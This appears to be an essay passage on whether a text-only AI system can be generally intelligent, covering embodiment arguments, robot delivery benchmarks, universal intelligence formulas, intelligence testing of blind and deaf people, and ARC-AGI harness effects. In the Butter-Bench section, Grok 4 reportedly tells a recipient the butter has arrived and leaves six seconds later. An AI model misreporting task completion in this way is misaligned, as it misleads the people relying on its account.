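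Surgery for blindness from birth provides another test. In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight as soon as they could see. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues answered the question in 2011 with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, soon after their operations. The patients matched blocks correctly 92% of the time by sight alone and 98% of the time by touch alone. When they had to pick out by sight a block they had only felt, they were right 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Some of them got much better at this within days.

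The surgeons repaired the patients' eyes, and the patients' brains then had to learn to use them. The patients had general intelligence before the surgery and were the same people after it, so an added sense doesn't in itself make a different mind. Their first scores are also a reason not to judge a text-only model by a failed first attempt at photographs typed out as text.

The patients then improved by looking around, whereas a deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed. A text-only model differs from a newly sighted child less in lacking an eye than in being unable to learn lastingly how to use one. The child also has the advantage of a brain that had already evolved for sight.

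A model might still learn to use a new signal within a single session, as text-davinci-003 got better at balancing a pole from numbers and scores. At two tokens per number, a context of a million tokens can hold about 1,900 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, with little space left for labels. An examiner could give a text-only model a thousand labelled pictures and test whether it recognises new ones better than at the start. There seems to be no published test of this kind with a text-trained model of 2026. Such a test would bear on the conceptual reply far more directly than another extended model, because the original model would be the one that learned.

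The second premise also needs a limit on how much engineers may add. A pocket calculator could play chess if it were given enough new parts, but the ability would come from those parts. One way to set the limit is to build the same extension without the original model, or with a weaker one, and see how much ability disappears. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did both. Without text training, Frozen scored zero on VQAv2. On a set of questions that also required outside knowledge, the full Frozen model scored 12.6% with four examples, and 6.6% when they substituted a language model of 400 million parameters. The text model evidently contributed a great deal. This is harder to say of Kimi K2.5, because its additional training was as large as the original.

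### When a text model calls a separate vision model

A developer can also leave the text model unchanged and pair it with a vision model. In *Be My Eyes* (2025), a small vision model answers questions about an image, while a text-only model does the reasoning. The text-only DeepSeek-R1, paired with InternVL3-8B, a vision model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the multimodal GPT-4o on all of the study's visual reasoning tasks. *SeeingEye* (2025) divides the work similarly and reports better results than larger single models. In a 2024 survey by Feng and colleagues, systems that used language as the link were generally weaker than those with a trained connector, so this approach improved quickly.

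*Be My Eyes* got worse results when it limited the models to one exchange. With more exchanges, the text model can ask follow-up questions, such as whether two lines in a diagram cross.

The score measures what the two models can do together. The vision model recognises what is in the picture, and the text model decides what to ask and what follows from the answers. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a geometry problem this way, the result is evidence about its reasoning but not evidence that it can see. A blind lawyer who questions a sighted assistant about a photograph likewise shows only legal skill. The AGI Society's warning against crediting one system with another's work applies here.

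But an ordinary multimodal model is divided in a similar way. CLIP had already learned to associate pictures with words when Merullo and colleagues connected it to GPT-J, and it did much of the recognising. People have specialised parts too, and we don't say that a person's visual cortex sees on the person's behalf. It would be arbitrary to say that a system can see if its parts exchange vectors but not if they exchange sentences.

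How much information the link carries is a better guide. Unlike a conversation between two models, a trained encoder can pass on details that have no convenient word. The two models are likely to do worst on tasks that depend on such details, such as judging whether two faces belong to sisters or guiding a hand towards a cup. Anyone who claims that a text model with a vision tool is an AGI should therefore name the whole system, and an examiner should test that system on tasks like these as well as on diagrams that words can describe.

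## Whether general intelligence needs a body or only a way to act

A text model that questions a vision model can find out that there is a cup on the table, but it can't pick the cup up. Critics who accept that engineers can add sight to a language model often object next that it has no body. They may mean any of four things:

- Development: intelligence can develop only in something that has a body.
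- Existence: nothing without a body can be intelligent, whatever its history.
- Demonstration: only a system with a body can show that it is generally intelligent.
- Interaction: an intelligent system must act on some environment and adjust to the results, but the environment needn't be physical.

These claims have different consequences for a text-interface system.

| Claim | System that answers one question and stops | System that works at a command line |
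|---|---|---|
| Development | Excluded, unless a body played a part in its training | The same |
| Existence | Excluded | Excluded, unless a command line counts as a body |
| Demonstration | Might be an AGI, but nobody could confirm it | The same |
| Interaction | Excluded | Allowed |

The development claim is about a model's history and has little to do with its interface. Under this claim, a model trained on years of robot experience could be generally intelligent even if people used it only through a typed chat window, but a model trained only on photographs could not, even if it were trained on every photograph on the internet.

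Some evidence from animals suggests that development depends on acting as well as sensing. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walkers learned to use their eyes normally to place their paws and avoid a drop, though the riders caught up within days of running free. This shows that movement matters for learning to guide movement by sight, but it is much weaker evidence that reasoning depends on movement.

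The claim that a general intelligence must have a body that can act is hard to defend, since adults such as Stephen Hawking have lost nearly all movement and remained brilliant. Its defenders can answer that a paralysed person still has a living body that feels hunger and pain. But this answer drops the requirement that the body be able to act, and they then need to explain what feelings such as hunger contribute to general intelligence.

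### Harnad's Total Turing Test

Turing used typed messages so that a machine's looks wouldn't count against it. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) agreed that looks shouldn't count, but thought that typed messages also left out abilities that should be tested. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, so well that a person can't tell the difference, which means the machine must be a robot. His later paper *Minds, Machines and Turing* puts both tests on one scale, with typed conversation as T2 and full sensory and bodily performance as T3.

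His main argument is short:

1. We judge that other people have minds only because they behave as we do.
2. People recognise, handle and describe things, as well as exchanging messages.
3. So a fair test of whether a machine has a mind must cover all these abilities.

Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without bodily abilities, even if the test never called on them. His reasons included the grounding problem and evolution, since many species can perceive and act without language but he knew of none that had language without perception and action. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects indefinitely from "hearsay". Language models now come close to this, although Harnad could still deny that they understand what they write.

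Harnad's remaining argument builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined answering Chinese messages by following a program's rules by hand. He would give the right answers without understanding any Chinese, so he concluded that running the program can't be enough for understanding. Harnad pointed out that this argument fails for a robot that sees. If Searle receives only the output of the robot's cameras, he isn't doing everything the robot does. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. But this shows only that Searle's argument can't rule out understanding in the robot, which might still understand nothing. Harnad himself held that no test of behaviour can prove that a machine has a mind.

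The strongest reply came from the philosopher Larry Hauser, whose *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993) presents Harnad with a dilemma. If language depends on bodily abilities, the typed test already checks for them indirectly and the robot is unnecessary. If language doesn't depend on them, a machine could understand language and still fail the robot test.

Robert French took the first option further in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, arguing that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous typed test. His examples included asking whether a made-up word would suit a breakfast cereal, which people answer from a lifetime of associations. French thought this made the typed test too hard to be useful. GPT-4.5, which has no body, has since passed for human in most of its five-minute conversations. A five-minute conversation isn't a rigorous test, but models do learn many of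 the relevant associations from text, as the studies of colour and taste found.

Hauser also objected that the Total Turing Test could exclude blind, deaf and paralysed people. Harnad had anticipated this and answered that researchers should model the normal case before the exceptions. He added that a mind probably wouldn't survive the loss of all its senses, a case that examples of blind or deaf people don't address. Hauser replied that there is no normal case, because many sighted people hear less well than many blind people, and every human has a poor sense of smell compared with a dog.

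Another problem with using the test as a standard for AGI is that it requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person. A robot that worked ten times as fast as any human would therefore fail unless it slowed down.

### A robot as the most convincing demonstration

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a body is needed both to reach AGI and to show that a system has reached it. Their argument about showing it has these steps:

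1. There is no agreed test for AGI, so recognising it depends on the judgement of informed people.
2. Superhuman chess, broad book knowledge and good answers to written common-sense questions have not persuaded these people, or would not be enough.
3. The real world is unpredictable, never repeats itself exactly and doesn't wait, so coping with it draws on many abilities at once.
4. So the most convincing evidence would be a robot that learns and performs a wide range of everyday tasks over a long period.

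The second step is weaker now that Chen and colleagues, Brockman, and Huang have all claimed that AGI has arrived without pointing to a robot. Many researchers disagreed, but often because the models were unreliable at text tasks. A system that ran a company's accounts and correspondence for a year without help might persuade some of them, but Tan and Jaiswal don't consider such evidence. What would convince people is also a separate question from what intelligence requires.

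Their definition of embodiment allows a "physical or virtual environment", but their proposed demonstration must take place in the real world. A system that existed only in a simulation could therefore have the body they require but could never give the demonstration.

One argument that AGI needs a body uses the example of judging whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. According to this argument, every explanation eventually relies on people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. That is true, but most of us also learn from other people which foods are safe, and text can pass on what they found. Text can't show the model the banana, but that limitation is a lack of sight rather than of a body.

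### Physical problems and the line around "cognitive" tasks

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argues from what "general" ought to include:

1. An AGI must be able to solve problems that start in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.
2. Symbols can't fully represent many of these problems, so no amount of symbol manipulation will solve them.
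3. Language models learn rules for manipulating symbols.
4. So AGI needs a different foundation, built on a body and interaction with the world.

Spiegel contrasts these problems with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal state. However, two people can play Othello entirely with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. The list of moves also determines where every piece is, whereas no description determines everything about a floor.

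If the second premise is about symbols of every kind, it would rule out any computer-controlled robot that does the dishes, because a robot's computer also works by manipulating symbols, in the form of numbers. GPT-6 Astra has already controlled a robot by processing tokens that represented the robot's state and camera images. The premise is more plausible if it is only about human language, which leaves out much of what a robot needs to know. That is a good reason to want a system to learn from camera and motor data, but it doesn't show that the system's output can't be text.

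The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a more basic doubt in 2026 about whether anyone can separate cognitive tasks from physical ones. Both Turing's line between physical and intellectual capacities and Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, which covers only "non-physical" tasks, depend on that separation. The doubt can be developed into an argument with two premises. The first is that a definition may leave out the requirement of a body only if it can specify which tasks are cognitive, and the second is that ordinary tasks mix thought and movement too closely for any definition to do so. An example from Tan and Jaiswal supports the second premise. Planning a robot's route seems purely cognitive, but it depends on how much headroom the robot needs and how much weight the floor will bear.

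The best reply to the view that general intelligence requires motor skill is that people can be intelligent without it. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and children with its more severe forms never walk. Arnold von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease in 2002 and found that their intelligence was in the normal range. Similarly, a person who cannot drive a lorry can still plan its route.

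This reply works against anyone who thinks intelligence requires motor skill, including Spiegel if he means that an AGI must untie the knot itself. It works less well against Mitchell's doubt, because it distinguishes between abilities within a person, while she is asking about tasks. Someone who has never held a spanner may be highly intelligent and still unable to work out why a bolt won't turn.

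### How written output becomes action

A model's output can change something only if software, a machine or a person responds to it. Commands and tool calls depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, to execute them. A person can also carry out instructions the model writes.

Program code has the advantage of running after the model has finished writing it. A model that takes a second to reply can write a program that reacts in a thousandth of a second, provided the model has anticipated what the program will need to react to.

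Robotics companies usually have a language model decide what to do next and a second network, called a vision-language-action model, turn each decision into gripper positions and joint angles. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model alone by using a robot too simple to need the second network. The robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner, and its own software handled obstacles. The language model called tools to drive a given distance, turn, take a photograph, view a map, go to a point on the map, wait, or message people. After each action, it received new pictures and an updated map.

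The job was to deliver butter in an office. Each model tried every task five times. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
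| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

People did so well with the same short list of commands that the commands can't have been what held the models back. Several failures were also errors of judgement. Grok 4 told the recipient that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned on the spot to get a better view of a bag, lost its bearings and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% score for route planning to luck, since the robot had drifted round a corner after repeated failures. Extra training for robotics didn't help either. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for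 robots, averaged 27%.

One observation supports the view that a mind has to know its own body. The models tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. A sentence of text fixed this, but nobody could list every such limitation in advance for a more complicated machine. Even after being told about the wheels, one model drove over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them, because it controlled the robot so badly.

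### A robot dog programmed by a language model

These models date from 2025, and a later experiment shows how quickly some results can change. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight employees with no robotics expertise into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Anthropic's best model at the time couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

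Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*'s second phase, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's sensors, the average times were:

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
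|---|---|
| Human team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Human team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Anthropic ran this study on its own model, with one team in each human group and only three trials of the model. The volunteers were beginners, so the result doesn't compare Claude with roboticists. Still, a nearly 19-fold advantage over the faster team is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

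The model's program failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The beginners' programs had failed in the same way. People using a hand controller could nudge the ball back, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues explain that nudging the ball requires quickly and repeatedly seeing where it went, comparing this with the last push and adjusting the next one.

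### Delay, precision and touch

In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), Eric Jang, then at the robot maker 1X, quantified the delay in language models' reactions. Large language models took about half a second to produce the first token of a reply, so they could react once or twice per second. People decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times per second. A ball rolling at one metre per second moves 50 centimetres before such a model begins to respond, and 10 centimetres before a person's next adjustment.

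Sending the movements as text takes time too. An arm with seven joints needs seven numbers per adjustment. At two tokens per number and ten adjustments per second, the model would have to generate 140 tokens per second. Faster computers will help, and Jang's figures may already be out of date, but a large model that reasons before it acts will probably always be slower than a small controller that doesn't.

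Text can express a measurement as precise as "12.347 millimetres", but a robot often can't determine the right number until it has touched something. People who turn a key feel it catch and adjust without thinking. Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost touch and the sense of limb position below the neck at 19. His intelligence was unaffected, but he had to relearn movement by watching his limbs and concentrating on every action, even standing up.

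Robots struggle with manual tasks even when no text is involved. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. One robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. Another could unlock a door with a key but took about five times as long as a person, and its maker's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of similarly difficult tasks. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for robots that plug in flexible cables, but they work in a factory arranged around them. Poor dexterity is therefore a weakness of AI in general in 2026, and adding vision and hearing to a text model wouldn't fix it.

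### Repairing a dishwasher by text

Suppose a dishwasher stops with water in the bottom, and its owner asks a text-only adviser for help. The adviser can guide much of the repair. It can list the likely causes: a blocked filter, a kinked hose, a jammed or broken pump, or a blockage where the hose meets the sink. It can put the easiest checks first and tell the owner to switch off the power before opening anything. If the owner reports that the pump hums but no water moves, the adviser can infer that something is probably jamming the pump. If the owner tests the pump's motor with an electrical meter and types in the reading, the adviser can say whether the winding is broken.

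Other steps require someone to see the problem, such as a hose flattened behind the cabinet or a sliver of clear glass in the pump. The owner can report only what they notice, and a beginner may look straight at the glass and type "nothing there". A camera would therefore help the adviser more than a better description would.

The rest needs hands: someone has to pull the machine out, release the clips, and turn the pump's small wheel with a finger to feel whether it moves freely. The adviser can delegate most of this without losing anything important, but whoever feels the wheel's resistance also has to judge whether it is normal. "A bit stiff" could describe a healthy pump or a failing one. An experienced repairer would know at once by feeling the wheel, but would have the same trouble as the adviser if they had only a beginner's description over the telephone.

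So Mitchell's doubt is partly justified. Most of the thinking in this repair can be separated from the handling, but a few judgements depend on touch, and one of them can decide whether the machine works again. If the repair succeeds, the adviser deserves credit for the diagnosis, and the adviser and owner share credit for the repair. A robot couldn't easily take the owner's place yet. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had even attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, a task that requires similar work in a cramped space.

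### Whether a textual loop counts as interaction

The repair has the structure that the interaction claim asks for. Let oₜ be what a system receives at step t and aₜ what it then does. There is a loop of action and feedback if

- aₜ depends on o₁, …, oₜ, so that the system uses what it has found out, and
- oₜ₊₁ depends partly on aₜ, so that its actions make a difference to what it finds out next.

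Both conditions allow o and a to be lines of text as well as sights and movements. A model working at a command line therefore meets them, as does the adviser that asks for a meter reading and changes its diagnosis in response, but a model that answers one question and stops does not meet both.

Text can connect a model to difficult environments, such as a busy server that fails while the model is investigating it, or a person who misunderstands instructions. A defender of embodiment could object that a command line is too tidy to count, since it waits for the next command and usually reports errors in words. That is true of most command lines, but it is an objection to easy environments, not to text. The main limitation of text is speed, because the system has to observe and act before the situation changes too much. It can do this through text when dealing with a blocked pump, but often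 not with a rolling ball.

The loop also weakens the development claim. Developers now train language models partly by letting them act in software environments and rewarding them when a program works or a task succeeds, so these models have learned from the consequences of their own actions as well as from people's writing. If intelligence develops through trial and error, this training should count in the models' favour. Anyone who thinks the trial and error must involve solid objects needs evidence that solidity matters for general intelligence, and the evidence from kittens and robots doesn't show that.

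A text-interface system with tools meets the requirement for interaction, within the limits of its speed. It doesn't meet a requirement for skilled hands, but neither do many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts.

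## What a standard tied to no particular sense would measure

The loop of observations and actions in the dishwasher repair is also the basis for a definition of intelligence that mentions no senses or body. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reduced psychologists' definitions to one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turned it into a formula.

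### Universal intelligence as a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

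Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E. The terms have these meanings:

- E contains every environment that a computer program can specify, including those that involve chance, as long as the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
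- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Every extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests reward the same preference. For example, the expected next number in 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

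Summing over environments makes this a measure of general ability. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a high reward at chess and very little anywhere else, so its total would be low. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it would get some reward in many environments.

Observations and actions in this framework are symbols from finite lists. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the agent receives "cold", "warm" or "hot", and in another it chooses among "left", "right", "up" and "down". The formula gives the same result whether "cold" comes from skin, a thermometer or a keyboard. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly, because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the sense organs.

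A text-only system therefore loses nothing under this definition by lacking vision. An environment that shows photographs sends them as symbols, and the system gets whatever reward it can earn by using them. Photographs would hardly affect the total, though, because an environment containing even one picture that no program can describe in fewer than 1,000 bits has a weight of at most about 2^(−1,000). Environments that require conversation in English also get almost no weight, since a program that specifies English is very long, and this is partly why the formula favors neither sight nor language.

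### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. This choice matters little for measuring complexity, because a translator between two machines has a fixed length, and switching machines changes any program's length by at most that amount. The choice affects the weights more, because they are powers of two, so a 30-bit difference in length changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

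Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. They imagined an environment in which starting with action α leads to a reward at every later step, and starting with action β leads to no reward ever. They then gave this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with α scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, regardless of what else either can do.

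Two of their proofs pose particular problems for the definition. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. And any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and they looked for a rule that would exclude them. One idea is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer.

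The choice of machine could also make a definition that leaves out the senses favour one of them through its weights. On a machine whose basic commands draw shapes, picture-like environments would have short programs and large weights. If the basic commands handled words, the weights would favour conversation instead.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports relating intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but doesn't accept Occam's razor as the reason for the formula's weights. Without some such reason, there is no agreed way to weight the environments when averaging over them.

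### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by running agents on a random sample of short programs. The estimate is usable, but it still depends on the language the programs are written in.

The formula also ignores time, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it thinks for a century before each move. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who thinks Legg and Hutter make the best case for "universal intelligence", suggests in the comments on Daily Nous that behaving suitably presumably includes behaving fast enough.

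José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe addressed the problem of time in 2010 with their "anytime" test. AGI Society describes it as a test of adaptive performance in automatically generated environments, designed for agents of different levels and speeds. It starts with very simple environments and short time limits, and the environments get harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails. The examiner can stop the test at any point and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

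In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic learning method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action. They had to build a separate interface for the people. People and Q-learning got similar scores, but small abstract environments give people little chance to use what they know. A standard that can't distinguish people from Q-learning isn't measuring general intelligence.

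François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from a different worry, which is that a system can gain skill through enormous practice or built-in knowledge without being intelligent. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

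Scope is the range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising reflects how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has received since. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right. Someone who learns new card games slowly but has become an excellent doctor isn't unintelligent, and a definition of AGI should give some weight to the doctor's knowledge.

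Chollet's measure is not tied to a particular sense, but the priors in its denominator make it hard to apply across senses. A sighted adult sees at once that five touching red squares in a coloured grid form one object. A model that receives the grid as rows of digits has to infer this from the digits. Under Chollet's formula, the person's visual system counts as a prior and should lower their score, but nobody has a convincing way to calculate by how much.

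### How psychologists test blind and deaf people

Psychologists have dealt with a human version of this problem for more than a century. Most intelligence tests combine spoken and visual subtests, and an examiner who gave all of them to a blind or deaf person would partly be measuring sight or hearing. Examiners who use the Wechsler scales, the best-known tests of this kind, usually leave out some subtests for blind or deaf people.

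| Person tested | Subtests usually left out | Subtests kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blind adult | Copying patterns with blocks, completing picture puzzles, matching or copying symbols at speed | Vocabulary, similarities between concepts, general knowledge, mental arithmetic, repeating digits |
| Deaf adult | Spoken vocabulary, general knowledge and other verbal questions, unless the examiner can sign them properly | Blocks, picture puzzles, symbols |

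Deaf people can also take tests that need no speech, such as the Leiter International Performance Scale, in which the examiner explains the tasks by gesture.

Other tests adapt a subtest to another sense instead of leaving it out. The Haptic Intelligence Scale, published in 1964 for blind adults, keeps the task of copying a pattern with blocks but replaces the coloured sides with rough and smooth ones, so the person can feel the pattern and rebuild it.

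Leaving subtests out assumes that the remaining ones still measure general ability. The evidence for this is that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a finding Legg and Hutter describe under the name "g-factor". Translating a subtest assumes that the new version requires the same reasoning. This is only partly true of the blocks, because people can see a whole pattern at once but have to feel it piece by piece and remember what they felt. The makers of the Haptic Intelligence Scale therefore compared blind people's scores with those of other blind people.

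On average, deaf people score close to hearing people on nonverbal intelligence tests but about 15 points lower on verbal ones. Psychologists generally attribute the gap to limited access to spoken language in childhood. An examiner who gave only the verbal half of a test would badly underestimate the intelligence of many deaf people.

Neither method carries over easily to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that performance on IQ-test puzzles correlates with other abilities, at best, "in one species". If a blind woman has an excellent vocabulary, an examiner can reasonably expect her to reason well about other things too. The same vocabulary in a text-only model is no evidence that it could learn to recognise a face. Comparing the model with other text-only models doesn't help either, since being the best of them doesn't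 make it as intelligent as a person.

### Equal information and unequal effort

The rough and smooth blocks illustrate a general problem that Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon described in 1987 in "Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words". They called two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that comes quickly and easily from one comes just as quickly and easily from the other.

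A simple game illustrates the difference. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this tiring. But if they write the numbers in a square, with 8, 1, 6 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle and 4, 9, 2 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is the same as noughts and crosses. Players can then see at a glance threats that they previously had to find by adding.

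The list of numbers and the square contain the same information, but which is easier to play from depends on the player. A program that checks the eight winning combinations one by one would play equally well from either. Larkin and Simon also stressed that ease of use depends on both the representation and whoever or whatever is using it.

The main obstacle to any standard tied to no particular sense is that an examiner can't guarantee that the same information will be equally easy for people and machines to use. A program can convert a picture into text without losing anything, though the text takes many tokens, so the examiner can always give both sides the same information. But if both get the picture, or both get the text, the form probably doesn't suit one of them. If each side gets the form that suits it best, the examiner has to know which form that is, and a difference in scores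 may come from the difference in form.

### ARC-AGI puzzles as pictures and as digits

Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI, to test his idea of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) explains that the ten colours are digits from 0 to 9 in the computer files and colours on the web page that people use. The two versions contain the same information, but they are certainly not equally easy for a person to work with.

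Most published human scores are for the coloured version. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 people on five puzzles each, with up to three attempts per puzzle. On average, people solved 76.2% of the puzzles in the training set and 64.2% in the harder evaluation set. Across both sets, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. Machines of the time solved fewer puzzles than people did and made different kinds of mistakes.

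Even the choice between text versions of the same input affects a model's performance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing the same grid and got the best results with comma-separated values. Less suitable formats typically lowered performance by about 10%. The worst results came from formats that are hard for models to write, such as lists of the coordinates of filled cells.

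*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that the best models matched or surpassed people on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style, when they received the puzzles as text. They did dramatically worse with pictures, which is how people receive the puzzles. With pictures, the models were better at stating the right rule than at applying it, so part of the difficulty lay in reading or producing the grids rather than in finding the rule. The researchers also warn that correct answers can overstate a model's grasp of the intended concept.

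Text was therefore the easier form for these models, and a text interface does not handicap a model on puzzles like these. Defenders who compare a model with people when both read digits may be using the form that is easiest for the model and hardest for people.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a handful of keys, undo an action or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes.

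A machine's score on a level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needs to finish the level and a is the number the machine needs. If h is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

People play ARC-AGI-3 on a screen, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that a model receives each frame as text. OpenAI investigated in July after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found two problems in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 42 frames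 of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

GPT-6 Astra's September results showed the same pattern at a much higher level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

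| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap between harnesses is large in every row. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol, the older model, had used the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

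The gap shows how much a harness can change a score. The Standard score understated what Astra could do with the same games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true only of the non-Standard arrangement.

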